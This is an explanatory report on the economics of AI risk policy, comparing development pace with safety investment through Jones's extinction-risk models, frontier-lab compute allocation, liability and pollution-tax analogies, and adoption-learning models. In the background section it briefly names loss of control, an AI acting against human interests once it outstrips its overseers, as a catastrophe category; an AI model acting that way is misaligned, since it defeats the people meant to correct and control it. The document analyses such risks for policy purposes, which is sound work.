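# How fast to develop AI and how much to spend on making it safe: two policy levers and the spillovers between them

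## Background: the two decisions and the economics behind them

A society that fears catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad levers. It can change how fast companies develop AI, or it can pay for work that makes AI safer at any given speed. Development intensity is the effort that goes into making AI more capable, and it sets how fast the most advanced systems improve. Safety investment is the money, people and computing power used to lower the risk from AI of a given capability.

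Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has written a paper on each decision. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) people should accept for the growth that AI might bring, and so when to continue rapid progress and when to stop. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He calls the two questions complementary and models them separately, leaving the safety budget out of the 2024 model and the choice of speed out of the 2025 one.

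Two kinds of catastrophe dominate this literature. People with bad intentions might use AI to do harm on a vast scale. Jones imagines a data centre full of AI biochemists, each of Nobel calibre, inventing a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. Or the AI itself might act against human interests once it is more capable than the people who are supposed to control it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated at a summit in 2023, covers a much wider range of risks, from fraud to effects on jobs, but the relevant ones here are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Some economic models count only an irreversible loss of control, so a probability from one work may include misuse while a probability from another leaves it out.

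Economists have long studied wars, pandemics and depressions, after which output recovers. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, starts from the point that extinction allows no recovery. It ends all future consumption and wellbeing, so even a small probability of extinction can greatly affect a calculation.

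Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely such an outcome is. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability above 10 percent. The results were first published in 2024, so the answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### What a frontier lab does with its compute

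In Jones's equations, spending on safety does not slow AI development, because the money comes out of household consumption. Gilson (2026), describing the same work for Stanford's business school, instead writes of diverting money from the AI race, which would slow development. The actual effect depends on which resources safety research uses, and inside an AI company the scarce resource is computing power.

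A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are examples. Its main input is compute, meaning specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes three uses for it:

- Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running existing models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work.
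- Capability research trains stronger models and runs the experiments that turn up better methods.
- Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

These uses compete because the same chips can do any of the three jobs and there are not enough chips. In the prospectus for its share sale, published in October 2026, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", as quoted in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The company also states that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic can order more, but it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the pool is nearly fixed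 in any given month. An hour of chip time used for safety research is therefore not available to serve customers or train a stronger model.

The prospectus also shows how one lab divides the pool. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of this served paying customers and at least 66 percent went into training, research and the company's own use of its models. Free public access made up the small remainder. The 66 percent includes safety research but doesn't list it separately. Gan assumes in his scenarios that capability research takes 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. He offers this split as a reference point, not a measurement, and the customer share looks too high, at least for Anthropic.

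Shares and amounts are easy to confuse here. Gan also assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months. Under that assumption, a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much safety compute after half a year. A lab could truthfully report that it had doubled its safety effort even if its capability effort had also doubled, leaving the balance between them unchanged.

The output of capability research is also one of its inputs. Much of AI research is software engineering, and AI models now do a good deal of software engineering, so each stronger model speeds up the work that leads to the next one. A lab that moves compute out of capability research today therefore loses some research speed later as well as now.

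The total amount of compute is growing very fast. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest spenders among US technology companies, plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled that total from the companies' guidance at the end of October, and *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, their plans for the year totaled roughly $640 billion. Actual spending in the third quarter was over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

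The figure covers capital spending of every kind, including Amazon's warehouses. It also measures the supply of compute rather than what labs devote to capability research, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to other companies. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains this in the case of Anthropic. There is little sign that this spending has ended the shortage of compute. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply.

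### Private gains and shared risks

Companies decide how much compute to buy and how to divide it, but their decisions also create externalities, or spillovers, which are benefits or harms to people other than those who decide. This is a standard reason in economics to doubt that the companies will choose well for everyone else. A lab that releases a stronger model collects the revenue, but if the model contributes to a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone. That includes the lab's owners and staff, so the company has some selfish reason to be careful, but their losses would be a tiny part of the total.

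Safety research, by contrast, has positive spillovers. When one lab finds a better way to test models for dangerous behaviour, the method protects people who didn't fund it, and rival labs can copy it. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh argues that because capability spending brings private gains while safety spending brings largely social ones, markets left alone will produce too little safety. This argument from incentives doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

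Safety also has features of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Street lighting is the textbook example, and the survival of humanity is an extreme one. Suppose any one of ten countries could fund a safety programme that costs 3 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. Together they would gain 10 at a cost of 3, but a country that paid alone would lose 2. Each country therefore does best to let another pay, which economists call free-riding. Leigh expects governments to free-ride because each can hope that others will fund the safeguards.

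The standard for judging all such choices is the social optimum, the choice that is best when everyone's benefits and harms count. Modellers usually represent it as the decision of an imaginary planner who cares about the whole population. The planner accepts some risk because AI may bring higher incomes and longer lives, and gives up some of those benefits only where the added danger outweighs them.

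Researchers disagree about whose interests to count. Jones leaves future generations out of his baseline calculation, while Leigh regards the unborn as the people with the most at stake. Private and social interests diverge either way, because far more people alive today share the risk than share the profits. A national government that counts only its own citizens is not the planner in these models.

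### How danger adds up

To compare policies that take different lengths of time, modellers express danger as a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards are convenient because they can be added up over time, which is not quite true of probabilities. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is a little below 12 percent because the danger in later months matters only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

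The gap becomes wide when risks are larger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose judgments Gan uses for his scenario, considers an 18-month period in which developers move at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its worked example puts the probability of catastrophe over that period at 75 percent, a judgment far above the survey medians. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month on average.

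Suppose that safety research halves the hazard throughout. The cumulative hazard falls to 0.69, but the probability falls by only a third, from 75 percent to 50 percent. In the milder example, the probability nearly halves, from 11 percent to just under 6 percent. Economists use "productivity" to mean how much a given quantity of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan notes that nobody has measured it.

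In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard, and the difference matters a great deal for questions of pace. State hazard builds up with the time spent in some condition. A family living on a flood plain, for example, faces more danger over twenty years than over ten. Step hazard, which some authors call transition risk, comes with each move from one condition to another, however long the move takes. Two operations under general anaesthetic carry about twice the risk of one, whether they are a month or a decade apart.

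AI brings both kinds of danger. A model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions or to help someone who misuses it, so this danger grows with the time spent at a capability level. Training a stronger model is a step to a system whose properties nobody yet knows, and the danger of that step comes with the gain in capability, however long that gain took.

Suppose an advance in capability carries a step hazard of 0.10, and the models already in use carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month until the advance is complete. If developers complete it in 12 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.22 and the probability of catastrophe is about 20 percent. If they take 24 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.34 and the probability is about 29 percent. Slowing down raises the probability here because the step is as dangerous as before and people live with the state hazard for twice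 as long. A complete pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard of the existing models continues.

This arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that safety knowledge does not improve during the extra year. Advocates of a slower pace would dispute this, because they want the time so that researchers can lower both hazards. The second is that risk is added until both cases reach the same capability level, rather than the same date. Over a fixed number of years, a slower developer takes fewer steps and spends more of the time with weaker, presumably safer models, so the comparison can come out the other way.

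## Are pace and safety spending separate decisions?

Economists who study accident law have worked with a similar pair of decisions for decades. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how much of a risky activity people do from how carefully they do it. A driver's level of activity is the number of miles he drives, and his level of care is the effort he puts into driving safely. Both affect how many pedestrians he can expect to injure.

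The distinction matters in law because the most common rule, negligence, controls only care. A driver pays for an injury only if he took less than due care, the level the court expects. A driver who always meets that standard never pays, so he has no reason to think about the accidents that careful driving still causes. Suppose a careful trip takes effort equal to 1 and leaves pedestrians with an expected loss of 2. For society, only trips worth more than 3 to him are worthwhile, but he takes every trip worth more than 1. Under strict liability, where he pays for any harm he causes, he would take only the trips worth more than 3. Businesses have the same problem. If careful taxi drivers never pay for accidents, fares don't reflect the danger to pedestrians, so passengers take too many rides.

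Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, models someone who engages in an activity, such as driving, z times for a total benefit of b(z), spends x on care each time, and each time causes harm h with probability p(x). The social goal is to maximise b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, whatever z is. The best level of activity is where the benefit of one more trip equals x + p(x)h. So in this model a planner can choose the level of care without knowing how much anyone drives, but needs to know how dangerous careful driving still is before choosing the amount of driving.

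For AI, development intensity is the activity and safety investment is the care. The fit is good but not perfect, and one difference is in how speed affects safety. Shavell counts a driver's speed as part of his care, since driving slowly makes each mile safer. Developing AI slowly makes each advance safer only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the risk. But a slower developer also makes fewer advances over a fixed number of years, much as a slower driver might cover fewer miles, and in that sense pace is a level of activity.

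The other difference is that Shavell treats more activity as repetition, so twice as many trips cause twice the expected harm. In AI development, each advance leads to a more capable system instead of repeating the last one, and the danger may rise faster than the number of advances.

### Producing less or polluting less per unit

Pollution economics has the same distinction. The law article *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* discusses factories alongside drivers. A factory can pollute less by installing filters or by producing less. In *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001) call the change in pollution per unit of output the substitution effect and the change in output the output effect. A tax on each tonne of pollution produces both effects. A tax on the factory's output produces only the output effect, because a factory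 that installs a filter still owes the same tax on each unit it makes.

Fullerton and colleagues calculate that, with plausible parameters, introducing a small tax on emissions raises welfare by more than twice as much as a small tax on output. The gap depends on how easily producers can replace pollution with other inputs. If every unit of output had to cause a fixed amount of pollution, the two taxes would have the same effect. Fullerton and colleagues say carbon dioxide from coal comes close to this case. Power stations could remove sulphur from their exhaust gases at a reasonable cost, but removing carbon created so much solid waste that disposal was prohibitively expensive. The practical way to reduce these carbon emissions was therefore to burn less coal.

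Rules that limit only pollution per unit of output have the opposite weakness. Goulder and Parry (2008), in *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, point out that a factory that meets an emissions standard pays nothing for its remaining pollution. Its prices stay too low and it produces too much, so a regulator with a fixed pollution target has to demand more cleaning per unit than would otherwise make sense. Fuel-economy standards, for instance, don't reduce how much people drive. Goulder and Parry cite an estimate that fuel taxes would save the same amount of petrol at about 65 percent lower cost than tighter standards, partly for this reason.

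For AI, the coal example corresponds to the view that safety research achieves nothing, which leaves pace as the only lever. Someone who thinks safety research works very well is closer to the sulphur case and should be reluctant to rely on slower development alone.

### Three tests

Pace and safety spending are separate levers in practice if one can change while the other stays fixed, if each has its own effect on risk, and if an outsider can observe them separately.

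A driver can take more care without driving less. Whether a lab with a nearly fixed pool of compute can invest more in safety without slowing down depends on where the extra compute comes from. In the split that Gan assumes, safety research starts with 5 percent of the compute. If that share grows to about 15 percent and the whole increase comes from compute that would have served customers, safety investment roughly triples and every new capability still arrives when it would have anyway.

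The reverse is also possible. If the lab halves its share of compute for capability research and gives the freed compute to customers, safety research keeps its 5 percent and development slows, but by less than half. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so half the compute gives about 71 percent of the research speed, and the slower lab has more total compute by the time it reaches the later stages. Development that would have taken 18 months takes about 22.

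So the two budgets can move independently, at least in the model, but their effects are harder to separate. Gan assumes that half of what the lab learns about safety at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because some of it comes from studying models already in use. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each capability level, even with the same safety budget. And if the lab won't cut the compute it uses to serve customers, extra safety compute has to come from capability research, so spending more on safety also slows development.

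**Separate effects on risk.** Gan writes the hazard in any month as

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard at the current capability level, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Pace and safety knowledge enter the formula in different places. A slower pace reduces the step hazard in any one month but also means more months at each level, while safety knowledge scales everything down.

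In the earlier example, an advance carried a cumulative hazard of 0.22 if it took 12 months and 0.34 if it took 24. If researchers had already found a way to halve both the step hazard and the state hazard, the totals would be 0.11 and 0.17. The extra year would then add 0.06 instead of 0.12, so an analyst cannot work out the effect of each lever separately and add the two.

**Observing them separately.** AI differs from driving in how easily the two decisions can be observed separately. Shavell asked why courts leave the level of activity out of due care, since including it would solve the problem of too much driving. His main answer is that courts aren't competent to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. They might also struggle to find out how many miles the person did drive, while the driver's care at the moment of the accident is easier to judge.

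With AI, the activity may be easier to observe than the safety spending. According to chip-monitoring research that Gan cites, outsiders can detect and measure large amounts of compute, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Safety research is much harder to identify because it uses the same chips as capability research, and a genuine safety project can also make models more capable. Anthropic has estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. This figure is useful but self-reported, and anyone checking it would have to agree with the company about which projects count as safety work.

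Shavell saw a version of this difficulty too, noting that the level of activity matters to his argument only because courts leave it out of the standard of care. Companies would choose badly on anything else that courts left out, and his example is research into safety technology. A court could probably establish whether a lab tested a model before releasing it, but would find it much harder to decide whether the lab had done enough research in the previous five years to make the tests any good. In economic terms that research is care, but the law may fail to control it, just as it fails to control mileage.

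Policy also changes what outsiders can observe. Sweden charged large heat and power producers for the nitrogen oxides they emitted. According to Fullerton and colleagues, the government assumed a higher than typical emission rate for plants without measuring equipment, which gave those plants a reason to install meters. So poor observability today is a weaker objection to treating the levers separately than a poor result on either of the other two questions.

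### Speed and care in numbers

Two separate decisions can still depend on each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer chooses one of three speeds and decides whether to take care. Each unit of speed causes an expected harm to other people of 60 without care and 20 with it. Care costs 30 in total. Net value is everyone's benefits minus all harms and costs.

| Speed | Benefit | Harm without care | Net value without care | Harm with care | Net value with care |
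|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 175 | 180 | −5 | 60 | 85 |

The social optimum is speed 2 with care, worth 90. A developer who receives all the benefit and bears none of the harm picks speed 3 without care and earns 175, which leaves society 5 worse off than with no development.

Now suppose a government requires care. The developer pays the 30 but still picks speed 3, because 175 − 30 = 145 is more than the 130 it would earn at speed 2. Care costs the same at every speed, so the requirement gives the developer no reason to slow down. The developer is like the careful driver who takes too many trips. Net value rises from −5 to 85, and would reach 90 only if something else brought the speed down to 2.

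In this example, most of the gain comes from the rule on care. A speed limit of 2 alone would raise net value only to 40. But this result depends on the assumption that care prevents two thirds of the harm. Suppose instead that care cuts harm only from 60 to 50 per unit. Net value with care is then 20, 30 and −5 at the three speeds. The best choice is now to take no care and develop at speed 1 or 2, which gives a net value of 40. A government that kept its old rule on care could reach at most 30, even at the best speed.

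Pace and safety spending are different decisions, but the best choice for each depends on the other. Moving from speed 1 to speed 2 adds 60 in benefits. With effective care it adds only 20 in harm, for a net gain of 40, but without care it adds 60 in harm, for no net gain. The net gain from effective care also rises with speed, from 10 at speed 1 to 50 at speed 2 and 90 at speed 3, because faster development creates more harm to prevent. So whoever sets the safety budget needs a forecast of the pace, and whoever sets the pace needs to know how well safety work performs.

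In Shavell's model, the best level of care does not depend on activity, because drivers incur the cost of care on every trip. The table instead treats care as a single cost that doesn't grow with speed. If care cost 15 per unit of speed, care and the remaining harm would total 35 per unit, compared with 60 without care, so care would be worthwhile at any speed.

The developer's behaviour would change too. If it had to take care costing 15 per unit, it would earn 130 at either speed 2 or speed 3. If care cost slightly more, it would slow down without any speed limit. Shavell reached a related result in 1980. The best standard of care is usually stricter when courts can't control activity directly, partly because expensive care makes people do less of the activity.

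Some AI safety work has a fixed cost, and some has a cost that recurs with each new model. Researchers have to develop a method for detecting deception only once if it works on many models, but a lab has to pay to test each new model. The more safety depends on research with a fixed cost, the more the right safety budget depends on the pace of development.

### Steering: what to develop, and in what order

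Nuclear power involved a choice about which technology to develop, as well as how fast to build it and how much to spend on safety. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recounts that heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But light-water reactors were used in submarines, private companies built on that work for civilian power stations, and the other designs fell behind. Society could have built fewer light-water reactors, spent more on making them safe, or developed a different reactor.

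For dangerous technology in general, this third choice is called differential technological development. According to Wikipedia's article *Differential technological development*, the idea dates to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). A society following it would delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 version doesn't require anyone to stop anything. If preventing a risky technology is too hard, people can still speed up protective technologies relative to it. A later working paper, *Differential technology development*, emphasizes relative timing and includes low-risk substitutes as well as protective technologies. Its model case is climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies.

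Timing of this kind is different from overall speed. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the defence against it in six, leaving one year of exposure. Slowing both to half speed would move the arrivals to ten and twelve years and lengthen the exposure to two years. Bringing the defence forward by a year would remove the exposure without delaying the dangerous technology.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows in advance which technologies will protect people. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats inventions as draws from an urn, where the risk of each technology is unknown until someone has invented it. The essay accepts that some orders of invention are more dangerous than others, but a planner who doesn't know the risks in advance can't choose a safer order. A critical comment on the essay lists two more of its arguments: powerful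 technologies such as AI can protect people as well as endanger them, and the people steering development have motives other than improving the world. The commenter is unsure but thinks these arguments are too weak to justify going ahead as fast as possible.

The prediction problem matters more for some technologies than for others. People could tell that solar panels emit less carbon than coal before the panels were widely used. The effects of a general-purpose AI model are much harder to predict, because the same knowledge of biology can help to design a vaccine or a virus. Steering is therefore more promising for specific defences than for broad kinds of AI.

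Gans models this uncertainty with two technologies that compete for a fixed number of scientists. Either may turn out to be harmful, and people learn about the harm only by using the technology. Surprisingly, a regulator can prepare for bad news by concentrating scientists on the leading technology, improving it enough to be worth using despite the harm, instead of spreading them across both to keep a fallback. If each improvement is worth 10 and the harm would be 15, a harmful technology has a net value of −5 after one improvement and should be abandoned, but a net value of +5 after two and should be kept.

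This argument does not transfer easily to catastrophic risk from AI. It depends on the harm staying limited as the technology improves, but the main worry about AI is that the danger grows with capability. It also depends on people surviving the discovery that a technology is harmful. The model is more persuasive about ordinary harms, and as a warning that diversity in research is not necessarily the cautious choice.

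In Gan's model, steering reduces to pace and safety spending. The model treats capability as a single number, so the only choices are how fast it rises and how fast safety knowledge grows. Gan describes moving compute between capability and safety research as a quantitative form of differential technological development. Ord's version of that idea fits this framework well, with safety research as the protective technology.

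The two levers of pace and safety spending do not cover a choice between two reactors, or between an AI system built to design vaccines and one built to do any task. One could describe such a choice as setting a separate pace for each technology, but then the pace of AI is no longer a single decision. A limit on a lab's total research compute would leave the lab to choose which projects to drop. It might well drop those that earn least, which could include the systems that would have protected people from the rest.

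## The best pace of development when safety work is held fixed

Suppose a planner can set the pace of AI development but cannot change how much safety research anyone does. Economists and philosophers who have studied how fast the planner should go give answers ranging from never starting to speeding up. They disagree mostly because they differ on how much they value extra wealth and whether they think waiting is safe.

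### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind his 2024 article, starts with a very simple trade. Each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses the number of years, T, that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the wellbeing that people get from consuming c. The first term is the probability that humanity survives, and the second is the wellbeing of the survivors. Death counts as zero.

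One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also brings extra consumption worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more dollar. The planner stops when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio today is about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the right side is 10, and the planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the right side is 5, which today's ratio already exceeds, so the planner should never start.

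How long the ratio takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility and describe it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones gets these results for a yearly risk of 1 percent:

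| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The table shows that two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to run the technology for two years or forty. It is not a forecast, since Jones describes his yearly risks as completely made up. Macroeconomists mostly set γ at 1 or higher. The blogger harsimony puts the measured value at around 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024). At that value, Jones's formula implies about 8 years of AI use and an 8 percent risk of extinction.

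Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much risk to accept. If γ is 2, the average American would accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept only 0.8 percent. So a pace that seems prudent in a rich country could reasonably seem too slow in a poor one.

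In this model, the planner's choice of how long to run the AI is in effect a choice of how far to take it. If the growth rate and the yearly risk both fall by half, the planner runs the AI for twice as long and ends up with the same consumption and the same total risk. All the danger is step hazard. Jones also assumes that the growth and the risk happen instantly, so nobody loses anything by waiting.

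### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model adds time, ordinary deaths and the possibility that AI cures diseases. In this model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and the planner decides how large a risk is acceptable.

With γ at 2, a year of life gives 6 units of wellbeing today and can never give more than 7, however rich people become. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, with one percentage point of that accounting for ordinary mortality. The future without AI is then worth 325 units. If AI made consumption infinite immediately, the future would be worth 7 / 0.02 = 350 units. Developing AI is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 325/350, or about 7 percent.

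Now suppose that AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The discount rate falls to 1.5 percent and the future with AI is worth 7 / 0.015, or about 467 units. The acceptable risk jumps to 30 percent. Extra wealth soon runs into the ceiling on wellbeing, but extra years of life don't. Jones's full set of acceptable risks shows the same pattern:

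| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Caring more about the distant future can make the planner accept less risk or more, depending on what benefits AI brings. When Jones lowers the discount rate with γ at 2, the risk the planner would accept in exchange for infinite consumption alone falls from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the longer lives of future generations now count almost in full.

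That last number is hard to believe, and harsimony traces the problem to how Jones treats population. Jones assumes a constant birth rate, though an AI that can double lifespans could presumably change that too. With a constant birth rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner gives every additional person full weight. The acceptable risk therefore rises linearly with population growth, until the planner would take almost any risk for a large enough future population. A society that repeatedly applied this rule would eventually destroy itself.

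As an alternative, harsimony proposes counting additional people for less as the population grows. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk of extinction is 52 percent under Jones's way of counting, 36 percent under a version based on the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under a version in which the value of additional people falls quickly. The logarithmic version is awkward because the logarithm of zero people is minus infinity, yet the calculation gives extinction a value of zero. Still, the range from 8 to 52 percent shows that Jones's cutoffs depend on a judgement about population that has little to do with AI.

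Jones anticipates some of this. In an example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy still justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. He also points out that his planner is indifferent between a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider the gamble worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

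### Learning before the harm becomes permanent

Jones's planner knows the size of the danger from the start. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent probability that the technology is harmful, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that probability, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

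When a disaster happens, each sector of the economy that uses the new technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to go back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that they harm learning. A sector should therefore switch only when the extra output it gains this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. At the start, the chance of getting stuck is only 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent a year, but the loss would be permanent.

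As evidence of safety accumulates, switching to the technology becomes worthwhile in more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best path is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly confident that the technology is safe.

A more productive technology can call for slower adoption. Harm in this model is proportional to the technology's productivity, on the view that better tools do more damage when people misuse them. The damage in a sector that can't switch back therefore grows as fast as the technology does. Discounted at 4 percent a year, it adds up to 1/(0.04 − g) times the first year's damage, where g is the technology's annual growth rate. This factor is about 71 when g is 2.6 percent and 500 when g is 3.8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Waiting also gives up relatively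 little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Early on, faster growth can still justify faster adoption, because the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. The result that faster growth is a reason to wait depends on the harm being permanent. If people could repair the damage within ten years, the factor would be between 9 and 10 at either growth rate, so faster growth would no longer be much of a reason to wait.

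In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the model concerns the pace of adoption and is little help in deciding how fast labs should build stronger systems. Humanity survives the disaster, so the model fits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that spillovers would lead companies to adopt the technology too early and perhaps in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy, so a sector that should wait the longest might adopt it first. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster, while letting others use it.

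### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite assumption, that people learn about harms only by using the technology.

The chance to learn from using AI can change whether people should adopt it. As an invented example, suppose AI is worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also does harm of 30 in each. One period of use is worth 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5 on average, so if nobody could learn anything, nobody should use it. Now suppose full use in the first period reveals whether the harm is real, and people can then stop. They lose 0.5 on average in the first period and have a 65 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second, for an expected total of 6.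 They should adopt AI at once, even though they expect to lose in the first period.

If nobody can stop after starting, full use loses 0.5 twice. Gans assumes that halving use halves the chance of revealing a harm, which makes it best to start at a little under half of full use. This plan has a reasonable chance of exposing the harm before everyone depends on the technology, and is worth about 1. More generally, Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner who learns from use more cautious than one who cannot learn, while a pessimistic planner may start earlier to learn.

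The better assumption depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials. They are less informative about a new social media algorithm, which may seem harmless in the short term but change behaviour over several years. Gans focuses on harms of this sort, along with job losses and misinformation, and treats catastrophic risks as mostly a matter for future systems. People have to survive a harm to learn from it, as in his model of two competing technologies. Smaller accidents might give warning of a catastrophe, but only if they happen before it and resemble it closely enough.

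In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people can learn about both by waiting and by scaling it up. A regulator oversees a company that knows at least as much as the regulator and likes gambles more than society does, either because others bear some of the harm or because the company takes an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or how much it likes gambles. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises faster or slower as evidence comes in.

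The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly. It can't guarantee a better outcome, since the company may have no extra information. Society doesn't lose if the company stays below the cap, because a company that is more willing to take risks than society will hold back only when the reasons for caution would persuade society too. The company's private information can therefore only slow development relative to the cap.

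Other policies can offer the same worst-case guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would still want to keep whatever happens. This is useful because a government can't easily bind its successors. The proof doesn't establish where the cap should be, and it covers only one company, so it doesn't account for labs that hurry because they fear a rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo also doubt that the time for a limit has come. They wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because stronger models had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

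### Standing still may not be safe

In all of these models, a society that stops developing new technology faces no catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops that assumption. Nuclear weapons and methods for engineering viruses already exist. If existing technologies carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year and nothing ever changed, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years and no chance of surviving forever.

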